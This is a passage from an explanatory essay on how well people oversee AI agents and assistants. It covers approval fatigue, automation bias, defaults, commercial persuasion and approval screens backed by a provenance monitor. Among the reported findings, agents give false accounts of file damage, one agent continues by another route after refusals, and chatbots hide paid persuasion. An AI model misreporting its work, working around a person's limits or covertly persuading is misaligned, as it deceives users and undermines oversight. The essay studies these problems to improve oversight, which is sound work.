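Anthropic published one such test in August 2026, when it announced that its automated action check, auto mode, would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to use the agent on a project set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text was different.

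Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that the check let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943.

The swap comes close to the counterfactual test because the testers were expecting another routine command and got a dangerous one instead. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers approved routine prompts at about that rate, making the command dangerous reduced approval by only 11 percentage points, to 86%.

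That comparison is rough, because the 97% comes from other people doing their own work. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so it is unclear whether everyone reads about one prompt in seven or one person in seven reads them all. In the second case, a minority of the testers were deciding.

The testers also had nothing to lose, so the difference may not have mattered to them. Some may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway to get on with the session. A programmer working on their employer's live database might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

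Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when people let agents run for longer. The experiment also measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, though auto mode rarely blocks harmless actions. The check is built to catch clearly dangerous commands, so the result is weak evidence about whether it would notice an action that is harmless but unwanted.

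### How much of this is fatigue?

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the people who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts also has some reason to expect the next to be harmless.

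Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the approvals, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Showing them fewer prompts might have lowered the approval rate by 12 percentage points at most, unless they had already developed a habit of clicking through prompts in their everyday work.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to explore what fatigue would do to an agent's safety. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

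r(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of reviews so far. If *C* is 25, asking about every action lets 57% of the dangerous ones through. Asking only about the riskiest 64% of actions lets 42% through, because the reviewer is less tired when a dangerous one appears. With any reviewer who tires like this, asking about more actions eventually makes the agent less safe. But the simulation overstates how much a company could gain by asking less often, because Turan's reviewer is perfect when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only 17% early on.

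People were much better at telling required actions from overreach in Yan's simulated day of email and travel. Those who approved each action allowed 94.1% of the actions their tasks required and 40.3% of the overreach, a gap of 54 points, compared with roughly 11 for Anthropic's testers. In one case of overreach, 27 of 34 people refused to let the agent post publicly that they were travelling.

Yan's participants had nothing at stake either, so low stakes can't be the whole reason Anthropic's testers did badly. One difference is that Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language. They also had no other work to do, while the testers were trying to finish a coding task that the prompts interrupted.

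People's sense of control wasn't a good guide to how much overreach they had blocked. Yan's participants reported high control in all three groups, although those who set their own rules blocked the least.

### Approving 97% of prompts and rejecting 39% of plans

A high approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped reading. If one prompt in a hundred should be refused, someone who reads every prompt and judges it correctly will still approve 99% of them, compared with 100% for someone who approves without reading. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts people see are probably for safe, routine commands.

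It compares the rejection rates for prompts (3%) and plans (39%), and suggests that people look at plans more carefully. That is plausible, because plans come up less often and describe the work in terms the person used when asking for it. But plans may also deserve rejection more often, since a sensible plan can still differ from what the programmer wanted, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for changes.

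Many people have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. These people decided to be interrupted less, but they did not decide on the commands that later ran.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to run without asking. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often careful reviewers prevented damage.

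*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what people prefer, because the approvals may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline. It also describes a person who refused several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route. The person couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

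### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action that caused it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

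These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they are hard to interpret. Suppose programmers ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions. About 6 manual sessions and 10 auto mode sessions would then contain serious harm, so auto mode would be more harmful despite its lower percentage. The rates across all sessions could also favour auto mode by more than the published figures do.

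The two groups of users also differed, because people had to turn auto mode on at that time, and those who did may have had more experience or safer projects. In the manual sessions, some of the harmful actions may never have produced a prompt, because so many users had written broad rules. The comparison is therefore useful for understanding the two products as people used them, but it doesn't show how an automated check compares with a person reading each command.

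Willison agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" but has doubts about the replacement. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that it stops attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. For example, an attacker could publish a software package that tells the agent to download files before running its tests, when the download actually steals data. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious damage, so that less depends on the person or the check.

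### When the system gives its reasons

A command is usually safe or dangerous, but many proposals require judgements on which sensible people disagree. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested such judgements in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an experiment led from Harvard Business School. They asked 228 people, 72 of them experts, to screen 48 real entries to a competition for ideas to improve global health. The screeners had about two and a half minutes to pass or reject each entry. Depending on the group, they saw no AI advice, a bare recommendation from GPT-4, or the same recommendation with written reasons.

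Because people in all three groups judged the same entries, the researchers could see how often people would have agreed with the AI anyway.

| What the AI recommended | Agreed without seeing it | Agreed with the bare recommendation | Agreed when it came with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on factual criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on matters of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

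When the AI rejected an entry on a matter of judgement, 76% of unaided screeners would have passed it. That fell to 44% when screeners saw the AI's recommendation and reasons. The AI therefore influenced the screeners, changing roughly two in five of the decisions it could have changed, but they were not rubber-stamping its recommendations, since a large minority still overruled it.

The written reasons raised agreement by 12 points on matters of judgement but made no clear difference elsewhere. Experts responded much like everyone else.

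Agreeing with the AI more often improved people's choices to some extent. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the study, reports that both groups with AI advice chose better than people working alone, but that the AI's reasons brought no further improvement. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, screeners in the study's latest version were less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong if they saw its reasons, and they rejected more entries that an independent panel of experts thought should go through.

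In a large experiment, Marusich and Kozuch Dhooghe (*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 2026) similarly found that written explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, and didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Wrong advice affects even doctors, who have much more training for their decisions than most people who approve an agent's actions. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial in which 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version of ChatGPT contained deliberate errors did significantly worse, although all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI.

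An experiment reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion* shows how much an AI's suggestions can sway the people reviewing them. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggested ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

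Doctors did better when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. This comes close to the counterfactual test, because each doctor's first answer shows what they would have decided without the AI. Overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. In the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 65% of the time.

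The doctors' judgment of the sources seemed to strongly affect whether they kept their own answers. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. The numbers are small, and the cause could run the other way, because a doctor who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more willing to judge that its sources supported it.

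A warning can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors saw six cases, three of them with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how reliable three other AI models rated each piece of advice. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They judged the advice better partly because other software had flagged which advice to doubt.

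In all of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good system is. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists. Only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong suggestion. This result is encouraging about patients' safety with this system, but it is weaker evidence about how closely the pathologists were checking, because there were so few errors to catch.

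### Professionals who overruled a score

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff on a child-maltreatment hotline who decided which calls to investigate. Software showed them a risk score for each call, and some scores were wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though overruling one required a supervisor's approval. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the staff used their experience and outside information to investigate some calls with low scores.

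*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at a selective American university. The researchers built two models that predicted which applicants the university would admit. The models were about equally accurate, but their scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. The experiment applied the counterfactual test to real decisions, which was ethically acceptable because neither score was known to be worse.

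Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The data don't rule out an effect of about one percentage point, which would matter because only about 4% of these applicants got in. The scores also usually differed by only one or two points. Still, the officers clearly weren't admitting people according to the score they saw.

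The score was meant to help the officers decide which applications to look at first. It didn't give them a decision to confirm, and they had essays and recommendation letters to read whatever the score was. An officer who saw "Admit" above a Confirm button might have behaved more like Anthropic's testers.

### Volume, stakes, evidence and expertise

Whether a proposal is worth reading depends on how many proposals there are and what is at stake. Suppose reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds, one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and approving that one destroys an hour's work. Reading each prompt then saves an average of 3.6 seconds of work, so a sensible person would skip the reading. If the dangerous command would destroy a hundred hours' work, reading each prompt saves an average of six minutes and is well worth doing.

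The same calculation shows why better systems can get less careful supervision. If the agent becomes a hundred times safer, rereading saves only 3.6 seconds on average, even with a hundred hours at stake. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* makes this argument with a formal model in which a very good AI can lead to worse joint results than a mediocre one because people stop paying attention. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research concluding that motivating people to check a system becomes harder and more expensive for a company as the system becomes more reliable.

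High stakes alone don't make people decide independently. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which Virginia judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, but were more lenient with young defendants than the scores implied.

Independent information seems to matter more, as long as people use it before they accept the system's answer. The hotline staff had information of their own, and the admissions officers had a whole application to read, while Anthropic's testers mostly had just the command. The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them but still followed wrong ratings, whereas the skin doctors, who had to answer first, kept most of their correct answers. The tasks differed too much to prove that answering first was the reason, and the earlier experiments on cognitive forcing had mixed results.

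Expertise helps when there is a right answer that an expert can recognise, as with the mammograms. It made no detectable difference among the competition screeners, perhaps because experts have no firmer grounds than anyone else for rejecting a plausible opinion about whether an idea is promising. The people who overruled scores most successfully were professionals who had information of their own and whose decisions had real consequences, so the studies can't show whether expertise, information or consequences mattered most.

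People who overrule a system are deciding, but they may decide badly. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service companies in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations tended to end up with worse employees. Lee and colleagues describe research on a Kentucky reform that gave judges a recommended bail decision based on a risk score. The research found that judges were more likely to impose harsher conditions than recommended on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants.

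## Whether defaults and guesses change what people end up with

People can read a proposal carefully and still end up with whatever the AI system picked, because the system makes some choices before it asks for confirmation. It may make one option the default, or guess at preferences the person didn't state.

Suppose a nurse going to a wedding in New York tells an assistant, "Book me a hotel near Times Square for Saturday." Several hotels would do, and the assistant picks a four-star one for $281, guessing that she would rather pay for comfort than save money. The booking form has breakfast already ticked, which is a default she can see and untick. The guess is harder to spot because the form doesn't show the $148 hotel a few streets away. The assistant's choice of hotel also becomes a default once it appears above a Confirm button.

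### What a preselected option does

Psychologists usually give three reasons why people keep a default. Changing it takes effort, it looks like a recommendation from whoever designed the form, and giving it up feels like a loss because people treat it as their starting point. The nurse might keep breakfast because she can't be bothered to untick it, because she assumes the assistant thinks it's good value, or because unticking it feels like losing a meal.

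*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Where the choice was yes or no, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

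Experiments like these apply the counterfactual test to whole groups. If ticking the box in advance raises the share of guests who buy breakfast from 40% to 67%, then 27 in every 100 guests would go along with whichever default they were given, assuming nobody goes against a default because it was set for them. The default determines what those 27 get, while the other 73 would make the same choice either way.

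The results varied widely around the average, and chance accounts for only about 2% of that variation. Of the 58 results, 46 showed the expected effect, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the opposite effect. Defaults worked better for purchases than for other choices and less well for environmental ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people hold weaker preferences about products.

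Two people also rated how strongly each experiment would trigger each of the three mechanisms. Defaults had more effect if they looked like a recommendation or like the existing state of affairs, but the effort needed to change them made no clear difference. Few of the experiments varied the effort much, though. Outside the laboratory it can vary a lot. Chile, for example, used to let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box, but later required a notarised statement.

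If people keep defaults more because they see them as recommendations than because changing them takes effort, making a default easy to change would do little to weaken it. Defaults set by an AI system could then also be stronger than those on an ordinary form, since the system appears to have compared the options for that particular person. The point about AI is only an inference, because the experiments date from 2017 or earlier.

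### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An autocomplete suggestion is a default for the next few words. It looks like a mild form of help because the writer can always type something else.

The best-known early test is the experiment on social media posts mentioned earlier, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which had 1,506 participants. Some of them might have echoed the assistant's opinion just to finish sooner, but Technology Networks reports that the assistant heavily influenced even the paragraphs that people spent several minutes writing.

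*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two more experiments, which some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published in 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some had no help, some had suggestions that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. The suggestions moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale and had more effect than the list.

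About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, yet their opinions shifted too. The power to refuse a suggestion therefore doesn't fully protect a person, because refusing it doesn't undo the effect of having read it.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who saw biased suggestions shifted from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while people who wrote without help didn't. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others straight afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. Most people thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

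The researchers built the bias in deliberately, so an ordinary assistant may have less influence. They also measured only short-term effects, so the influence may fade. But people seem unlikely to correct for a bias that they don't notice and that a warning doesn't remove.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Participants felt in control of their writing even as they accepted suggestions from an opinionated assistant. One participant who disagreed with the assistant's stance still accepted a few suggestions, while thinking about how to delete them. According to the study, this sense of control may have hidden the assistant's real influence, which was over the ideas that came up. The traveller who chose among three shortlisted trains was in much the same position.

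### The top row of the shop

When an agent shops for someone, the layout of a page can influence the agent before the person sees anything. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and asked agents to choose one for a shopper with no particular requirements.

Agents running on three different models were all more likely to pick products in the top row. GPT-4.1 also favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand half. If Claude picked a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, it would pick the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. With Claude or GPT-4.1, a seller who moved up from the bottom row could roughly double the price without losing sales.

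Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini shifted its choices from the bottom row to the top row, so the same request in the same shop could lead to a different purchase after the update.

The order in which offers arrive can matter even more. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, customers' agents contacted businesses and received offers. The agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever accepted the third. The leading models showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results, so position seems to have affected them less in a list of names than on the mock shop's product page.

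Taking the first acceptable offer may have done harm in this market, though it is sensible when offers are much alike and waiting is a nuisance. When a search returned a hundred businesses instead of three, the benefit customers got from their purchases fell by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them. A customer who saw only the final proposal wouldn't know that the agent hadn't compared it with other offers.

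These are 2025 models, and a later test of 28 models suggests that the better ones do consider the options. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) found that five models, all small, picked the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time, whatever it was like. One of the other 23 still picked the first one 81% of the time.

### Filling in what the request leaves out

Models that compare the options properly still need some estimate of what the user values. PriceBench measures the preferences models default to when the user hasn't stated any. In each test, a model chooses between two or three hotels from a set of 179 real ones in New York.

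In the pair from the nurse's example, the $148 room is in a three-star hotel with a review score of 8.0, and the $281 room is in a four-star hotel with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper room, while Phi-4 Mini and DeepSeek-R1 7B chose the more expensive one. On identical tasks, the average price of the rooms booked ranged from $247 a night with GPT-5.4 to $393 with Phi-4 Mini.

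Kireyev works out each model's taste from its choices. Suppose a hotel's appeal to a model rises by *q* for each extra review point and falls by *b* for each unit of the logarithm of its price. At a price of $250, one more dollar then lowers the appeal by *b*/250, so one review point is worth about:

250 × *q* / *b* dollars

For GPT-5.4, *b* is 7.02 and *q* is about 3.0, so a review point is worth $107. A point is worth $222 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three. A company that switched its travel assistant to a smaller version to save money could therefore cause its customers to pay more for hotels.

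The models also tended to value quality more than studies of human guests suggest people do, although the dollar amounts depend on how the test presents the hotels. A model's typical guess may therefore be a more expensive hotel than the person would choose.

As with the reunion hall, neither hotel is a mistake, so checking the booking wouldn't reveal an error. If she would have approved the $148 room just as readily, the model's preference decided which hotel she got and cost her $133, which makes this decision substitution even though the guess was reasonable.

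Both shopping experiments told the models to choose, so they measure what the models guess, not how often the models would have asked. How accurate a guess is depends a good deal on the information the system already has about the person. Wu and colleagues built software to predict people's data-sharing choices, and it was much less accurate without a record of their earlier choices. An assistant that has never booked a hotel for the nurse has no such record.

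A person can remove some of the guesswork by adding a few words to a request. When Allouah and colleagues told their agents to prioritise price and ignore position, the agents became much more sensitive to price but still favoured some parts of the page. The nurse could keep the assistant from guessing that she wanted an expensive hotel by adding "nothing fancy" to her request, but the order of the listings would still affect which cheap hotel she got. Whether the assistant should ask her about price first depends on how much is at stake and how likely it is to be wrong, as in Horvitz's rule.

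### Messages people regretted sending

A draft message is a guess about what someone wants to say. Suppose the nurse has fallen out with her sister, the bride, and asks an assistant what to write to her. If she sends the draft unchanged, the assistant has chosen how she apologises, and perhaps whether she apologises at all.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for situations like this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated the conversations for three risks: that the person would come to believe something false, would adopt the AI's value judgements in place of their own, or would hand over actions that ought to express their values. The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone really values.

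The severe form of each risk was rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic, which published the research. For actions, a case is severe when someone hands over many decisions across different parts of their life. Asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, and a single message to the sister probably would too. Mild cases of each kind occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

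The risk depended heavily on the subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some of the relationship conversations, people asked what to say to a romantic interest, appeared to send the answer word for word and came back for the next line. The assistant wasn't imposing its choices, since people generally asked for this help and rarely objected to what they got.

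About 1 in 5,600 conversations showed signs that someone had done something that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent the AI's message to a partner or relative and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." The true rate is probably higher, because many people who regret a message won't tell the chatbot. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves or took from a friend, and the study doesn't compare how often that happens.

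People gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than to conversations in general. Ratings were below average when someone had acted against their own values, which is unsurprising because the researchers often identified those cases by the person's regret. More worryingly, people who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations highly.

Only some people leave ratings, and they rate a whole conversation instead of a particular piece of advice. The AI's severity ratings were also inexact, since over 95% fell within one level of a human's rating but there were only four levels. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat immediate approval as proof that a guess was right. A developer that trained its models on users' ratings could end up encouraging these conversations. In a test on 360 invented prompts, a model that Anthropic had trained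 to judge answers neither favoured nor discouraged disempowering replies overall.

### When a good guess beats a menu

Some default is unavoidable. A list of hotels has to start with one of them. An assistant that guessed nothing would have to ask the nurse about beds, floors, breakfast and cancellation before booking a room, and she asked for help partly to avoid those questions.

A default can also give people what they would have chosen anyway. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites an experiment on organ donation in which 82% of people agreed to donate when that was the default and 42% agreed when the default was not to donate. When people had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. If that is the best evidence of what people want, the default to donate raised agreement by only 3 percentage points, while the other default lowered it by 37. But about a fifth of people declined when they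 had to choose, and a default that suits most people may still be wrong for them.

A guess tailored to the individual could work better than one default for everyone, as long as the person already has a fairly settled preference. If the nurse has booked cheap hotels on her last ten trips, another cheap hotel is a good guess and probably more useful to her than a list of forty.

The autocomplete experiments suggest a risk when preferences are less settled. If an assistant suggests an opinion and the writer comes to share it, the writer will sincerely approve the finished text. The assistant's guess then looks accurate partly because it changed the writer's opinion. A developer can't detect this from acceptance rates and would need to know what people thought beforehand, as the researchers did in the second experiment.

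A wrong guess also matters less if the person can easily undo it. Both hotels in the nurse's example offer free cancellation, but she can't take back a message once her sister has read it. Free cancellation helps only if she finds out about the cheaper hotel in time and takes the trouble to switch.

The defence is weakest when the company behind the assistant profits from a particular choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive. They promoted a randomly chosen fifth of the catalogue, so the promoted books were no better on average than the rest. People choosing at random would have picked a promoted book about 20% of the time. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table gives the average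 score.

| How people chose | Picked a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, promoted books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, promoted books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

In this experiment, a chatbot's arguments for a book affected people's choices much more than the book's position did. Moving from search to a chatbot that only listed promoted books first made no significant difference to how often people chose them, but a chatbot that argued for them more than doubled the rate. The warning and "Sponsored" labels together lowered it by less than 6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

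Participants could swap their book for $1, and those who had dealt with a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Only about a third had kept the book to begin with, so the drop amounts to roughly one in seven of them. Most of them still preferred their book to $1, but that doesn't prove it was the book they would have liked best, so they may have been worse off. A similar push toward a hotel could cost someone over a hundred dollars.

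The shop may also have an interest in what an assistant chooses. Allouah and colleagues tested AI agents and found that a "Sponsored" tag cut a product's chance of selection from 10% to about 8% or 9%, but an "Overall Pick" badge, which the shop itself awards, raised it to between 20% and 43%. Even if the nurse's assistant earned nothing from her booking, it could still choose the hotel that the booking site most wanted to sell.

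## Whether people can tell what was proposed and why

The nurse with the $281 hotel could have read every word on the booking form without learning about the $148 one. To give an informed answer, she needed to see what the assistant had left out. For other tasks, people may need to see their original instruction, exactly what the system is about to do, the combined effect of that action and earlier steps, and reasons they can check, but most approval prompts show only the next step.

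### A file for the auditor

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to check a company's supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw rows from the invoices into a file called report.csv, and later asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

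The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is the right recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine unless the person knows what went into the file and remembers the limit they set. If the agent had asked to send the file to the wrong company, the person could have spotted the problem from the recipient's name alone.

Opening the attachment would also reveal it in this case. But few people will open every file an agent wants to send, and a file doesn't always show where its contents came from.

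### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen matters. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four screens. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

The plain prompt briefly described the action. The second screen added the exact arguments, such as which file the agent would send and to whom. The third added the user's original instruction and a full chronological log of the agent's steps.

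The fourth screen had the same facts as the third but connected them. It quoted the instruction at the top and put a statement of the consequences just above the buttons. In the invoice example, the statement began "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and added that the agent would send it to the auditor. People could open the steps that supported the statement, but they still had to judge for themselves whether the action broke the instruction.

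| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved harmless requests more often than unsafe ones, by 37 percentage points with the plain prompt and 62 points with the linked statement. Some people who seem to be rubber-stamping requests may therefore just lack the facts they need to refuse.

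Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of connecting them is less certain. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the linked statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Only 20 people used each screen, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory.

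People decided about five seconds faster with the linked statement than with the full log, but took twice as long as with the plain prompt. They also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, 103 out of 120 instead of 110. The drop could be due to chance, or the extra detail may have made people more suspicious. For instance, a harmless file of totals also comes from raw invoice rows, so someone reading quickly might refuse it.

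These drawbacks would matter more in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 break an instruction and people respond as they did in the study. The linked statement would stop about three more unsafe requests than the plain prompt, but people would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and spend nearly five more hours reading. A company might accept this for confidential files sent outside the company, but is unlikely to accept it for every file an agent edits. People would probably also read less carefully if they rarely saw an unsafe request.

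The linked statement didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the statement or the log. If the agent had copied the raw rows into a spreadsheet, summarized the spreadsheet and put the summary into report.csv, one sentence might not explain the connection well enough. Hossain and colleagues suggest a diagram or a step-by-step account for these cases.

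### Who writes the statement

The volunteers always saw correct statements. In real use, software has to write the statements, and an agent that has misunderstood its instructions is unreliable at describing what it has done.

Hossain and colleagues therefore built a monitor that records the agent's actions and their effects and does not use the agent's own account. Each file the agent creates inherits the history of everything used to make it. If raw rows go into draft.csv and draft.csv goes into report.csv, the history of report.csv includes the raw rows. The monitor compares that history with the instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if part of the record is missing, "unknown".

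In 120 test cases where an action would have broken an instruction, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. When the record was incomplete, detection of violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 64%.

A monitor this good could also block actions without asking anyone. In another test, blocking everything it flagged or couldn't assess cut the runs in which an agent did something forbidden from 52 to 6 out of 120. Completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues propose that the monitor handle the clear cases and send those it can't assess to a person, with a note about what evidence is missing. That seems a better use of someone's attention than asking them to repeat a check that software does well.

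But nobody has tested whether people would notice a wrong statement. A confidently worded sentence above the buttons could mislead people more than an untidy log, because people reading the log have to work out the consequences for themselves.

### Commands and their effects

An approval prompt can show the exact command without explaining what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of its 290 reports of agents misusing files. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described weaknesses or ways harm could happen.

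In one case, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The approval prompt contained a script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, replaced the word and searched for the result. Someone would need to know the command language to tell that the script changed one word. Short commands can be just as unclear. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever setup.py contains.

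The agent's own account may not be accurate either. In 68% of the reports that recorded an agent's reaction to the damage, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account. One agent erased a file and immediately afterwards reported that there had been no problems. People are probably more likely to report striking failures, so these figures don't show how often agents misreport their work in general. They are still a good reason not to rely on an agent's summary when deciding whether to accept its changes.

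The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system that shows people the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. The agent works normally, but YoloFS holds its changes separately. At the end, the user sees which files the agent has modified, deleted or renamed, and keeps or discards the changes. The user still confirms before the real files change, but no longer has to predict what a command will do.

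The agent can inspect these effects as well. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. The changes in the other three looked consistent with the agent's goal, so they stayed in place for the user to review.

YoloFS can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so it has to get the user's permission before the agent opens a sensitive file. It also covers only files, so it wouldn't help someone who had already let an agent email report.csv to the auditor.

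### What programmers look at

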